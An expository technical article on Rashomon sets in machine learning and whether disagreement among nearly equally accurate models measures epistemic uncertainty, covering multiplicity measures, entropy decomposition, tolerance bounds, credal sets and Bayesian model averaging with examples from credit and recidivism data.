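# Whether disagreement among equally good models measures epistemic uncertainty

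## What a Rashomon set is and what epistemic uncertainty means

In machine learning, a Rashomon set is the set of all models in a chosen class that fit a dataset almost as well as the best model does. These models can rely on different variables and give different predictions for the same person. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing the true relationship between inputs and outcomes, rather than from chance in the outcomes. Many researchers take disagreement among good models as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. Others think it mostly reflects something else, such as chance differences in training.

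In *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) fitted seven kinds of model to a dataset of credit histories released by FICO, a large US credit-scoring company. The dataset has 23 variables per person and records who defaulted. Boosted decision trees reached a test accuracy of 72.3% and logistic regression 73.1%, a gap well inside the variation between test samples, but the two models relied on different variables. Scrambling an external risk score raised the loss of the trees by 18% and that of the logistic regression by 2%. Scrambling a measure of revolving debt raised the loss of the trees by 3% and that of the logistic regression by 23%.

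For an applicant with a good external score and credit cards close to their limit, the trees could easily put the risk of default low enough for a loan while the logistic regression puts it too high. The lender can't use accuracy to choose between the two answers. US credit law requires lenders to justify a refusal, and *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (2024) points out that this is harder if an equally accurate model would have approved the loan.

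### The Rashomon effect

The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film *Rashomon*, in which four people give very different accounts of the same crime. The statistician Leo Breiman (2001) used "Rashomon Effect" for the situation in which many different equations in a class have about the same minimum error. For example, an analyst who wants the best linear regression on five variables out of 30 has about 140,000 subsets to choose from, and generally many of them come within 1% of the lowest error. Breiman wrote out three such equations as an illustration. No variable appears in all three, and only one appears in two. He also trained a small neural network 100 times on simple data, changing only the random starting weights, and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error.

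Breiman worried about explanation, because each equation implies a different account of which variables matter. Rudin (2025) concludes from this in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that people who model how data arise could not determine which model generated the data.

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, give the formal definition. Let F be the class of models under consideration, L(f) the average loss of model f on the training data, and f̂ a model in F with the lowest loss. For a tolerance ε ≥ 0, the Rashomon set is

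R(ε) = { f ∈ F : L(f) ≤ L(f̂) + ε }.

The set depends on the data, the model class, the loss and the tolerance, and an analyst chooses at least three of these. Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun (2022), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification*, found that how much the models conflict varies considerably depending on whether "nearly as good" is judged by the loss, by how well a model ranks cases by risk, or by how well its probabilities match observed frequencies.

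### Measuring disagreement

The two standard measures for yes-or-no predictions come from Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*. Both start from a baseline model h₀, the one a lender or court would actually use, and compare its labels on n cases with those of the other members of the set:

ambiguity = (1/n) Σᵢ max over h in R(ε) of 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)]

discrepancy = max over h in R(ε) of (1/n) Σᵢ 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)]

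Here 1[·] is 1 when the labels differ and 0 otherwise. The two definitions differ only in where the maximum is taken. Ambiguity is the share of people whose label would change under at least one good model, which can be a different model for each person. Discrepancy is the largest share whose labels would change under a single good model, so it cannot exceed ambiguity.

A toy problem from the same paper shows how discrepancy and ambiguity can differ. It has 25 points on each corner of a square, and diagonally opposite corners share a label. No straight line separates the labels, so the best linear classifier gets one corner wrong. That can be any of the four corners, so there are four equally good classifiers even at a tolerance of zero. Any two of them differ on two corners, so discrepancy is 50%. Every corner's predicted label depends on which classifier is chosen, so ambiguity is 100%.

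On real data the numbers are lower but still large. Marx and colleagues used records of 5,380 people from COMPAS, a dataset on rearrest in the United States. The best linear classifier had an error rate of 32.7%. Among classifiers at most one percentage point worse, discrepancy was 17% and ambiguity 44%. These figures come from an exact search over all linear classifiers. When they instead fitted 1,100 logistic regressions with varying penalties, they found a discrepancy of 7% and an ambiguity of 10%. Disagreement among only some of the models is a lower bound on disagreement in the full set, and may be far below it.

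Discrepancy also has an upper limit. Where two yes-or-no classifiers differ, exactly one of them is wrong, so the share of cases on which they differ cannot exceed the sum of their error rates. This gives discrepancy ≤ 2L(h₀) + ε, where L is the error rate. But a large number of good models need not mean severe conflict. For COMPAS the limit is about 66%, far above the 17% that the search found. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) similarly report that, on a different dataset on prison inmates, models of similar accuracy agreed substantially more than worst-case guarantees suggest.

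Counting conflicting labels is a crude way to measure disagreement, however. Most classifiers produce a probability, and the label records only which side of a cut-off, often 0.5, the probability falls on. Hsu and Calmon (2022), in *Rashomon Capacity*, give the example of one model that predicts 0.49 and another that predicts 0.51. Ambiguity counts their opposite labels as a full conflict, though anyone who saw the two probabilities would draw nearly the same conclusion from them. Counting labels can also miss large differences. Watson-Daniels and colleagues built two classifiers with almost equal loss (0.41 and 0.42) that give identical labels, yet for one case the first predicts a risk of 9.3% and the second 40.0%.

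Watson-Daniels and colleagues instead work with the predicted probabilities. The viable prediction range for a case is the interval from the lowest to the highest probability that any model in the set assigns to it. Ambiguity and discrepancy then count probability changes of at least a chosen size instead of flipped labels. On a medical dataset about apnea, with a tolerance of 1% and a minimum change of 20 percentage points, they found an ambiguity of 95.8% and a discrepancy of 1.2%. This means that for nearly every patient, some good model changes the predicted risk by at least 20 points, but no single good model does so for more than about one patient in eighty.

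### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

None of these measures refers to uncertainty about the truth, which can be aleatoric or epistemic. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference with two questions. Will this coin land heads or tails? Does the Swahili word "kichwa" mean head or tail? Someone who speaks no Swahili may be equally unsure about both. Uncertainty about the word is epistemic because it comes only from a lack of knowledge, which a dictionary can remedy ("kichwa" means head). Uncertainty about the toss is aleatoric because it would remain even if one knew the coin's exact bias. Researchers dispute whether epistemic uncertainty can equivalently be defined as the part that more data removes.

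The line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on the setting. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show that two groups that overlap on one recorded variable may separate completely once a second variable is available, so that what looked like chance can be learned. The "true function" must therefore be defined relative to the recorded inputs. For a yes-or-no outcome, it is f*(x), the probability of a "yes" among cases with inputs x. In the credit example, this is the default rate among applicants with exactly the same 23 entries as the person in question. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about f*(x), and aleatoric uncertainty is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains for someone who knows f*(x).

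A single predicted probability cannot show how much of the uncertainty comes from chance and how much from ignorance. If one coin is known to be fair and another has a bias that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the predicted chance of heads is 1/2 for both. The prediction for the second coin averages over its possible biases, so it doesn't show that the bias is unknown.

### Splitting the entropy

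Recovering the difference requires looking at the models before averaging them. The usual method measures uncertainty by entropy, which for a distribution p is H(p) = −Σ p(y) ln p(y), summed over the possible outcomes y. Entropy is zero when the outcome is certain. With two possible outcomes, it is largest when they are equally likely, at ln 2, or about 0.693 nats (units of the natural logarithm). *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2017) derives the split as follows.

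Let model m predict the distribution pₘ for a given input, let wₘ be its weight, with weights that sum to one, and let p̄ = Σ wₘpₘ be the averaged prediction. The total uncertainty is H(p̄). If someone revealed which model was correct, the uncertainty left over would be H(pₘ), and on average Σ wₘH(pₘ). This is the aleatoric part. The rest is the part due to not knowing the model:

H(p̄) − Σ wₘH(pₘ) = Σₘ wₘ Σ_y pₘ(y) ln[pₘ(y)/p̄(y)].

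The right-hand side follows from writing out both entropies and substituting p̄ = Σ wₘpₘ in front of the first logarithm. For each model, the inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far pₘ lies from the average p̄. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two are equal. The whole expression is the mutual information between the outcome and the identity of the model. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) gives the version for an ensemble of M networks, where each weight is 1/M.

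With two models of equal weight the arithmetic is short:

| Predictions of the two models | Labels at a 0.5 cut-off | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | opposite | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | same | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.49 and 0.51 | opposite | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.0002 |
| 0.093 and 0.400 | same | 0.558 | 0.491 | 0.067 |

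The pairs 0.9 and 0.1, and 0.5 and 0.5, have the same average and the same total uncertainty. Disagreement between the models accounts for about 0.37 nats of that total, more than half, in the first pair and none of it in the second. Mutual information also puts the two problem cases for labels in a sensible order, since the pair with the same label has over 300 times as much of it as the pair with opposite labels.

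For a yes-or-no outcome, the variance version is p̄(1 − p̄) = E[p(1 − p)] + Var[p]. Predictions of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.25 = 0.09 + 0.16.

If the weights are posterior probabilities, mutual information equals the amount by which learning the outcome for this input would, on average, reduce the entropy of the posterior over models, so it indicates where new data would be most informative. Depeweg and colleagues tested this on 750 artificial data points in three clusters, with noise of varying strength. The epistemic part was high in the gaps between clusters, where data were scarce, but total uncertainty did not identify those regions.

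Mutual information is an imperfect measure of epistemic uncertainty. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) adopts it because it is widely used, has a conceptual foundation and has worked in practice, but acknowledges that it has drawbacks. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) lists several, including that mutual information is not largest under complete ignorance. For the coin of unknown bias, where every bias is equally likely, it is ln 2 − 1/2, or about 0.19 nats, which is about half the value for the two models that predict 0.9 and 0.1. *An Isotropic Approach* prefers the variance version, but Hüllermeier and Waegeman had already noted that variance is not largest in the uniform case either. It is 0.083 for the coin and 0.16 for the two models.

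### What the set stands for

Computing mutual information requires a weight for each model, and the definition of a Rashomon set doesn't provide them. For each input, Hsu and Calmon use the weights that make the mutual information largest, then convert the result to a scale from 1, when all models agree, to the number of possible classes. The models that predict 0.9 and 0.1 score about 1.44 out of 2. This score is a worst case by construction, and whether a worst case is the right thing to compute depends on what one takes the set to be.

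Epistemic uncertainty can be expressed as a range of predictions. Each model is either still possible or ruled out, and no possible model counts for more than another. Hüllermeier and Waegeman trace this idea to version space learning, an idealized setting without noise in which a single mistake on the training data eliminates a hypothesis. The prediction is the set of all answers that the surviving hypotheses give. A Rashomon set relaxes this test by keeping every model whose loss is within ε of the best, and the viable prediction range is the natural way to summarize the predictions of those models.

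Treating the set as a weighted sample means giving each model a probability. In the Bayesian case, this is the model's prior probability times the likelihood of the data, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. A model that barely meets the tolerance then usually gets less weight than the best one, and an extreme prediction counts only as much as the combined weight of the models that make it.

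Nobody can list all the good neural networks for a problem, so researchers train some number of them and keep the good ones. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, call the result an empirical Rashomon set, because it contains only models that the chosen training procedure can reach. They trained pools of 100 networks, varying one source of randomness in each pool: the initial weights, the order of the data, or the random switching-off of units during training. Varying the initial weights often produced fewer models within the tolerance but more disagreement among them. So the size of such a set is a poor guide to how much its members disagree, and both depend on which source of randomness the researcher varied.

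Under any of these readings, one can compute a number D(x) from the spread of the models' predictions for an input x. The question is when D(x) equals, bounds or ranks the uncertainty about f*(x). Equality is the most demanding of the three. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) proves a result of this kind for a predictor that outputs a distribution over probabilities. If that distribution matches how the true probabilities vary among the inputs that the predictor treats alike, then the predictor's aleatoric estimate equals the average true aleatoric uncertainty over those inputs. For a bound, it is enough that f*(x) lies between the lowest and highest predictions in the set, because no member's error can then exceed the width of that range, though it may be much smaller. For a ranking, the models need only disagree more on inputs about which the data provide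 less information. A lender who only wants to know which applications to pass to a human loan officer could use a ranking even if every value of D(x) were wrong.

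## The case that every model which fits about equally well could be the true one

Disagreement bounds the possible error most clearly in version space learning, where outcomes involve no chance and any mistake on a training example rules a model out. *Information, prediction, and query by committee* calls the set of remaining models the version space. Suppose the true function belongs to the model class. It fits every example, so it is always in the version space. If all the models in the version space give an input the same label, that label must be correct, so an error is possible only where they disagree. When two of them give an input different labels, either model could be the true function.

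Suppose, for example, that numbers from 0 to 1 are labeled "low" below a hidden threshold and "high" above it. If the highest known low is 0.42 and the lowest known high is 0.47, the models that fit these labels are the thresholds between those two numbers. They all label 0.30 low and 0.90 high, and they disagree only inside the gap. Learning the label of 0.30 would eliminate none of them, while learning the label of 0.445 would halve the gap whatever the answer.

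Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky (1992), in *Query by committee*, used this game as a test case for choosing which examples to label. Their algorithm trains a committee of models on the same data, then selects the input on which they disagree most to be labeled next. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, applied the same reasoning to classifiers that may decline to answer. They proved that if there is no noise and the true function is in the class, a learner can produce a classifier that never errs when it answers. Such a classifier answers only where all functions in the version space agree.

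Without noise, the data also rule out bad models quickly. A model that is wrong on a share e of all cases fits n independent examples perfectly with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. With 10,000 models and 5,000 examples, one can be 95% confident that every model that fits all the examples is wrong on less than 0.25% of cases.

### Noisy outcomes

When identical inputs can have different outcomes, even the true function makes errors, and a worse model can make fewer on the training data by luck. We therefore have to allow some tolerance instead of requiring a perfect fit, and a short proof shows how large a tolerance is enough.

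Let L(f) be the loss on the training data, as before, and let L_true(f) be the average loss over all the cases that the same source could produce. Let f̂ be the model with the lowest training loss and f° the model with the lowest true loss. Suppose that the two losses differ by at most δ for every model in the class. Then

L(f°) ≤ L_true(f°) + δ ≤ L_true(f̂) + δ ≤ L(f̂) + 2δ.

The outer steps use the assumption, and the middle step holds because no model has a lower true loss than f°. So if ε ≥ 2δ, f° is in the Rashomon set, and the set's range of predictions for any input includes the prediction of f°.

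For a finite class, Hoeffding's inequality supplies δ. For a single model with a loss between 0 and 1, the probability that the training loss from n independent examples misses the true loss by more than δ is at most 2·exp(−2nδ²). For a class of M models, the probability that this happens to any of them is at most M times as large. Take 10,000 models, 5,000 examples, 95% confidence and the 0-1 loss, which is the share of wrong labels:

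2 · 10,000 · exp(−2 · 5,000 · δ²) = 0.05, so δ ≈ 0.036 and ε ≈ 0.072.

If the best model gets 70% of the training labels right, the set must include every model that gets at least about 63% right. Analysts often use a much smaller tolerance, such as the one percentage point that Marx and colleagues allowed on COMPAS. Justifying that tolerance by this argument would require about 258,000 examples. The number of models matters far less, since increasing it from 10,000 to a million raises ε only to 0.084.

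A tolerance of 0.07 is safe, but a smaller one may be enough. The proof allows for chance to raise f°'s training error above its true error while lowering f̂'s, but when two models agree on most cases, chance shifts their training errors by similar amounts. Bernstein's inequality takes this into account. If no two models in the class differ on more than a tenth of cases, it lowers the required tolerance to about 0.023, which is still more than twice the usual 0.01.

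The proof shows only that the best model's prediction lies within the range of the good models' predictions. If the good models put an applicant's risk of default anywhere from 10% to 50%, the proof gives no reason to think the best model's figure is more likely to be 20% than 45%. Judging that requires weights, such as the posterior probabilities that Bayesians use.

The proof covers the best model in the class, but that model is the true function f* only if the class is well-specified and the loss rewards correct probabilities, as the log loss does. The log loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the outcome that occurred. With the 0-1 loss, which depends only on labels, the proof covers the best labels but not the probabilities behind them.

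Noise also changes what unanimity guarantees. El-Yaniv and Wiener's *Agnostic Selective Classification* shows that a learner allowed to abstain on some inputs can match the best model in the class on the rest, and that under certain conditions the region where it abstains shrinks as data accumulate. The learner can still be wrong when it answers, because the best model can be wrong.

### Where the range is wide

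A set that gave every input a wide range would cover the truth and be useless. To measure epistemic uncertainty, the range also has to be narrow where the data are informative. Ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalizes large coefficients, allows an exact check. Hsu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation*, give its Rashomon set as an ellipsoid around the best coefficients ŵ:

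(w − ŵ)ᵀ A (w − ŵ) ≤ ε, with A = XᵀX + λI.

Here X is the table of training inputs, λ is the strength of the penalty, I is the identity matrix, and ε applies to the total loss instead of the average. Over this ellipsoid, the prediction wᵀx for an input x takes every value in

ŵᵀx ± √(ε · xᵀA⁻¹x).

The term xᵀA⁻¹x is small in directions where the training inputs vary a lot and large where they hardly vary. Suppose two uncorrelated variables have sums of squares of 100 and 4 in the data, and the penalty is negligible. A one-unit change in the second variable then widens the range five times as much as a one-unit change in the first. In this case, the models in the set disagree more about an input the less information the data contain about it.

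If an analyst uses a fixed tolerance, such as accepting every model whose average loss is within 0.01 of the best, the tolerance on the total loss grows in proportion to the number of examples. A grows in the same proportion, so the two cancel, and ten times as much data of the same kind would leave the range about as wide as before. For the range to shrink as knowledge grows, the tolerance on the average loss must shrink too, as 2δ does.

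### From disagreement to epistemic errors

Ali, Lahoti and Gummadi (2021), in *Accounting for Model Uncertainty in Algorithmic Discrimination*, explicitly connected disagreement to epistemic uncertainty. They wanted to equalize error rates between social groups, but only for errors that come from ignorance (epistemic) rather than chance (aleatoric). To separate the two, they call a case ambiguous if two good classifiers label it differently. They argue that if the class of classifiers is complex enough for the data, all errors on unambiguous cases are aleatoric, because no other good classifier would have avoided them. All epistemic errors then fall among the ambiguous cases, possibly along with some aleatoric ones.

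Ali and colleagues tested this on 10,000 artificial points. Two large clusters held 4,500 points each, and 95% of the points in each had the same label. Four small clusters held 250 points each. They then flipped up to 20% of all labels at random. The ambiguous region stayed on the small clusters at every noise level, as it should if disagreement depends on how scarce the data is and not on label noise.

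However, the classifiers in this test were straight lines. The small clusters come in neighboring pairs with opposite labels, and no line that separates the two large clusters can also separate either pair, so more data in the same proportions would still leave several lines about equally good. Ali and colleagues count such errors as epistemic because a more complex model would fix them, but their argument assumes a model class that is already complex enough. The experiment is better evidence that random label noise does not create disagreement among simple models than that disagreement indicates a shortage of data.

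Rudin and colleagues argue more broadly that if good models give many different predictions for a case, the data and the modeling choices have not determined the answer. They add that an analyst who reports only the best model hides this. In effect, they suggest computing the viable prediction range. The coverage proof supports doing so, but only if the tolerance is large enough and the range includes the predictions of all the models within it.

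### Credal sets from relative likelihood

A tolerance of 0.01 has no obvious meaning as evidence. Löhr, Hofman and colleagues (2025), in *Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood*, instead use a threshold on relative likelihood, a measure from classical statistics. A model's relative likelihood γ(h) is its likelihood divided by that of the best-fitting model. They keep every model with γ(h) ≥ α, for a threshold α between 0 and 1, and treat those models' predictions for an input as a credal set.

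For example, suppose a fair coin lands heads six times in ten. The best-fitting bias is 0.6, and the true bias of 0.5 has a relative likelihood of 0.82. A cut of 0.9 keeps only biases from about 0.53 to 0.67, which excludes the true bias, while a cut of 0.2 keeps biases from about 0.32 to 0.84.

This is still a Rashomon set. The log loss is the negative log-likelihood divided by n, so γ(h) ≥ α is equivalent to L(h) ≤ L(ĥ) + ln(1/α)/n, where ĥ is the best-fitting model. The tolerance, ln(1/α)/n, shrinks as n grows. At α = 0.2 and 5,000 examples, it is about 0.0003.

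Löhr, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, cite Wilks' theorem to relate the cut α to a confidence level. Under regularity conditions and with enough data, −2 ln γ of the true model follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom for each free parameter, so the confidence level depends heavily on the size of the model. A cut of 0.2 keeps the true model with a probability of about 93% if the model has one parameter, but only about 2% if it has ten. Neural networks have millions of parameters and generally violate the theorem's conditions, so a given α has no known confidence level for them.

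Nobody can compute the exact set for a neural network either. Löhr and colleagues (2025) approximate it in three steps:

1. They train one network as well as they can and take its likelihood as the maximum.
2. They give each of 20 further networks a different starting bias. Adding 100 to the output for one class makes a network almost certain of that class before training, and different networks start with different classes. The credal set therefore begins as nearly every possible distribution.
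3. They stop training each network when its relative likelihood reaches a preset target. The targets are spread between α and 1.

For each class, the lowest and highest probabilities that the 20 networks assign form an interval. The credal set contains every distribution in which each class's probability falls within its interval.

Testing coverage requires knowing the true probabilities, which most datasets do not record. Löhr and colleagues used three datasets in which many people labeled the same item, and treated the distribution of labels as the true probabilities. ChaosNLI has pairs of sentences, each with 100 judgments on whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, about 51 people labeled each test image. QualityMRI has 310 medical scans that radiologists rated for quality. With 50 to 100 labels per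 item, the share of people who chose a label can easily differ from its true probability by several percentage points, so these tests measure coverage of estimated probabilities.

On all three datasets, lowering α raised coverage, the share of items whose label distribution fell inside the credal set, but also widened the intervals. A rival method that trims outliers from an ordinary ensemble reached only low coverage. On ChaosNLI, however, the intervals from an untrimmed ensemble lay on the same trade-off curve between coverage and width as the new method.

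In a second test, Löhr and colleagues checked whether the width of the credal set separates familiar from unfamiliar images. They trained on CIFAR-10 and measured each image's uncertainty as the highest minus the lowest entropy in its credal set. They then mixed in off-distribution images, including some from SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. The score is the AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty than a random familiar one, so guessing would score 0.5.

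| Cut α | AUROC for SVHN | AUROC for CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.948 | 0.916 |
| 0.8 | 0.906 | 0.884 |
| 0.6 | 0.862 | 0.852 |
| 0.4 | 0.739 | 0.796 |
| 0.2 | 0.582 | 0.700 |

Lowering the cut from 1 to 0.2 thus improves coverage but nearly destroys the ability to recognize house numbers as unfamiliar, so a set that bounds the truth well can still be bad for ranking inputs by epistemic uncertainty. Löhr and colleagues explain that networks with a low likelihood also disagree about familiar images, which makes disagreement less useful for telling familiar images from unfamiliar ones.

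The theory of plausible models also explains little of the best score. At α = 1, the exact set contains only the best-fitting model, or several if they tie, so with a single best model there would be no disagreement. The disagreement used to detect SVHN came from 20 networks, all trained toward the best fit from different starting points. An ordinary ensemble scored 0.957.

Two later methods avoid training many networks. *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (Hofman, Löhr et al., 2026) starts with one trained model and adds a constant to its output for one class, raising or lowering the constant until the likelihood of the training data falls to the cutoff. The class's probabilities at the two extremes form its interval. This takes little enough computation to work for very large models, but the constant is the same for every input. The width of an interval therefore depends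 only on the probability the model already gave the class, so two inputs with the same prediction get the same width, however many similar training examples each has.

The method in the 2026 paper by Löhr and colleagues still depends on nearby data but no longer uses a model class. It counts the training examples that resemble the input, weighting each by its similarity, and keeps every distribution that explains their labels well enough. With a local estimate of 50% and a cutoff of 0.2, evidence worth ten examples gives a range of 24% to 76%, and evidence worth 1,000 gives 47% to 53%. If the trained network measures similarity well, this range behaves as a measure of epistemic uncertainty should, but it no longer describes disagreement among good models.

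### Obtaining the models

The coverage proof requires the whole Rashomon set, which existing algorithms can find for a few model classes. TreeFARMS, an algorithm from 2022, finds every sparse decision tree within the tolerance by proving that large parts of the search space contain no such trees. Rudin and colleagues report that TreeFARMS and similar tools for additive models and scoring systems take minutes on most problems of reasonable size.

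When the question concerns particular cases, an alternative is to search for a conflicting classifier for each one. The analyst forces the classifier to change its label for that case, minimizes the loss under that constraint, and checks whether the result is within the tolerance. On the artificial data, an exact version of this search took Ali and colleagues 19,227 minutes, or about 13 days. Their approximation took five minutes and, at a tolerance of 0.05, found conflicts in 36% of cases, against 38% for the exact search. A different approximation, which looks for classifiers that disagree with the best one as much as possible overall, found only 17%. On COMPAS, with a tolerance of 0.01, the same two approximations marked 50% and 12% of people as ambiguous. The data, model class and tolerance were the same, so the gap comes entirely from how thoroughly each method searched.

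Hsu and colleagues propose dropout as a faster way to generate alternative neural networks than retraining with new seeds. They take one trained network, randomly switch off or rescale some of its units, and keep the altered networks whose loss stays within the tolerance. On six tabular datasets, dropout produced each model 29 to 306 times as fast as retraining did, and it usually found more disagreement. On the bank marketing and mammography datasets, retraining found almost none. An adversarial search, which pushes the weights toward each possible answer for each case, found the most disagreement but took over 1,000 times as long as dropout.

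Dropout is limited too, because it explores only models close to one trained network. Hsu and colleagues note that for very large networks it can find less disagreement than retraining. They suggest retraining a few times and applying dropout to each resulting network.

A partial collection of models gives only a lower bound on disagreement, so a reported lack of disagreement may just reflect a weak search. This is the main practical difficulty for the view that any good model could be the true one, because the view's guarantee covers inputs on which all good models agree, and a sample of models cannot establish that they all do.

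### Whether a small collection is enough

The evidence is mixed on how much a small collection misses. Löhr and colleagues warn that the members of an ordinary ensemble cluster around the best fit and so represent the wider set poorly. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, found that a small collection can reveal most of the disagreement. They used TreeFARMS to list over two million sparse trees for COMPAS within a tolerance of 0.05. For 52% of people, at least one tree's prediction differed from the others. With only 500 trained trees, the figure was 48%.

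The two collections differed in what the researchers varied. Ordinary ensembles use the same data for every member and change only the seed. Frohnapfel and colleagues gave each tree a random sample one fifth the size of the training data, and also varied its depth, splitting rule and seed. In a separate experiment on US employment data, they kept the training sample fixed and varied only depth, splitting rule and seed. With 253 trained trees in each condition, this produced clearly fewer conflicts than resampling the data did. So the variety of the models matters more than their number, and varying the data supplied much of that variety.

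The choice of measure also matters. A single dissenting tree marks a person as a conflict, so a few hundred varied trees can find most conflicts without including the most extreme models, which are needed to cover a probability. When Frohnapfel and colleagues counted only people on whom a substantial minority of trees dissented, the small collections gave a figure that was too high on two datasets and too low on a third. One reason they give is that enumeration counts every tree equally, while training favors some trees.

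The model class and the tolerance probably helped too. The best tree for COMPAS had three leaves, so there was far less room for hidden alternatives than in a neural network. A tolerance of 0.05 also admits many trees that ordinary training produces. Rudin and colleagues note, however, that CART, a tree algorithm from the 1980s, rarely produced a tree in the Rashomon set, even across many subsamples of the data.

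However, more conflict between models is not always better evidence of ignorance. Frohnapfel and colleagues also built an artificial dataset in which a fair coin decided the labels of half the points. They treated an even split between the models as the correct answer for those points, and models trained on fresh samples came close to it. But the true probability at those points is exactly 50%, and thousands of examples show it. The trees disagreed because each had to output a single label, which depended on chance variation in its training sample. Ali and colleagues' straight lines were not flexible enough to fit noise in this way. If the models predicted probabilities and were scored with log loss, good models would have to agree on about 50%, and most of the conflict would disappear.

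An experiment on a model class that can be fully enumerated could reconcile the two findings. It would compare the full set of models that fit about equally well with two small collections, one that varies only the seed and one that also resamples the data. The comparison would cover the share of people with conflicting labels and the range of predicted probabilities. If the resampled collection matched the full set on labels but gave narrower ranges, both findings would be right. A few hundred varied models would then be enough to flag doubtful cases, but not to bound the true probability.

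## The Bayesian view that models count by their posterior probability

The range from the lowest to the highest prediction treats all the models in a Rashomon set alike. Bayesians instead weight each model m by its posterior probability, which is proportional to its prior probability p(m) times its likelihood, the probability that it gave to the outcomes that occurred:

p(m | data) ∝ p(data | m) · p(m).

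If a model has adjustable coefficients, p(data | m) is its average likelihood over the coefficient values that the prior allows. Bayesian model averaging then predicts with all the models at once:

p(y | x, data) = Σₘ p(y | x, m, data) · p(m | data).

Suppose three models estimate a loan applicant's risk of default at 10%, 20% and 50%, and their posterior probabilities are 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05. The weighted average prediction is 15.5%, with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the models. With equal weights, the average would be 26.7% and the standard deviation 17 points. To a Bayesian, equal weights would overstate the lender's ignorance, because the data have made the 50% model improbable.

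Hoeting, Madigan and colleagues (1999), in *Bayesian model averaging*, recommend averaging because analysts who select one model and treat it as the source of the data become overconfident. In their examples, averaging also predicted new cases better. The statistician David Draper commented that the gains should be small when there are many observations per variable. In a study of liver disease, 81% of the patients whom averaging placed in the high-risk group died, compared with 75% and 72% for two methods that select a single model. Draper called this result "hardly a rousing victory" because each figure had a standard error of 5 or 6 points.

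A Bayesian calls a collection of models a sample from the posterior only if each model was drawn with probability equal to its posterior probability. The share of sampled models that predict a borrower will default then estimates the total posterior probability of the models that predict default. Suppose one model has a posterior probability of 0.9 and predicts repayment, while nine others share the remaining 0.1 and predict default. In a list of all ten models, 90% predict default, but in a large posterior sample only about 10% do.

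Listing every good tree and retraining a network with new seeds are not designed to sample from the posterior. If the probability q(m) that a procedure produces model m is known, one can correct for this by weighting each model by p(m | data)/q(m). This is easy for a complete list, where q is the same for every model, but nobody knows q for ordinary network training.

### Occam's window

Bayesians had their own version of the Rashomon set before machine learning adopted the term. Madigan and Raftery (1991), in *Model Selection and Accounting for Model Uncertainty in Graphical Models*, studied models of which variables depend on which. Ten variables allow about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ such models, far too many to average over. Their method, Occam's window, reduces the number in two steps:

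1. It drops every model whose posterior probability is less than 1/C of the best model's. They used C = 20, by analogy with the usual 0.05 cutoff for statistical significance.
2. It drops any remaining model that contains a simpler model with a higher posterior probability.

The first step defines a Rashomon set by posterior odds instead of loss. The second step has no counterpart in the usual definition of a Rashomon set. Madigan and Raftery acknowledged that C depends on the context, and cited suggested values of 10 to 100 for general use and 1,000 for forensic evidence in criminal cases. According to *Dynamic Model Averaging in Large Model Spaces Using Dynamic Occam's Window* (2014), later implementations used cutoffs lower than 1/20, which keep more models.

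Madigan and Raftery applied the method to six risk factors for heart disease in 1,841 men. It kept four models, with posterior probabilities of 52%, 40%, 5% and 4%. The two leading models differed on whether strenuous physical work affects the ratio of two blood proteins directly or only through other factors, but the evidence that family history was independent of the other five factors was decisive. With a different class of models, the method kept two, at 92% and 8%. A third, which differed from the leading model only in leaving out the link between smoking and blood pressure, fell just outside the window. With a slightly larger C, it would have been included, and the results would have shown some uncertainty about that link.

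Madigan and Raftery explicitly deny that Occam's window is an approximation to the full average. They argue that scientists discard models that predict far worse than their competitors, so there is no real uncertainty about the discarded models. They also point out that these models may have a large total probability even though each one has very little. If the best model has 1,000 rivals, each a thousandth as probable, the window drops them all, although together they are as probable as the best model.

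For a strict Bayesian, discarding those rivals is a serious error, because the probability that one of them is right is as large as the probability that the best model is. *Bayesian Model Averaging of Chain Event Graphs for Robust Explanatory Modelling* (2022) defends the window by questioning the prior. Analysts often lack the time or expertise to give implausible models a low prior probability, so the many poor models together keep enough probability to blur the result until the analyst has an enormous amount of data. The disagreement is therefore about whether the analyst believes the prior. If the equal priors were only a convenience, the total probability of the discarded models isn't a reason to keep them.

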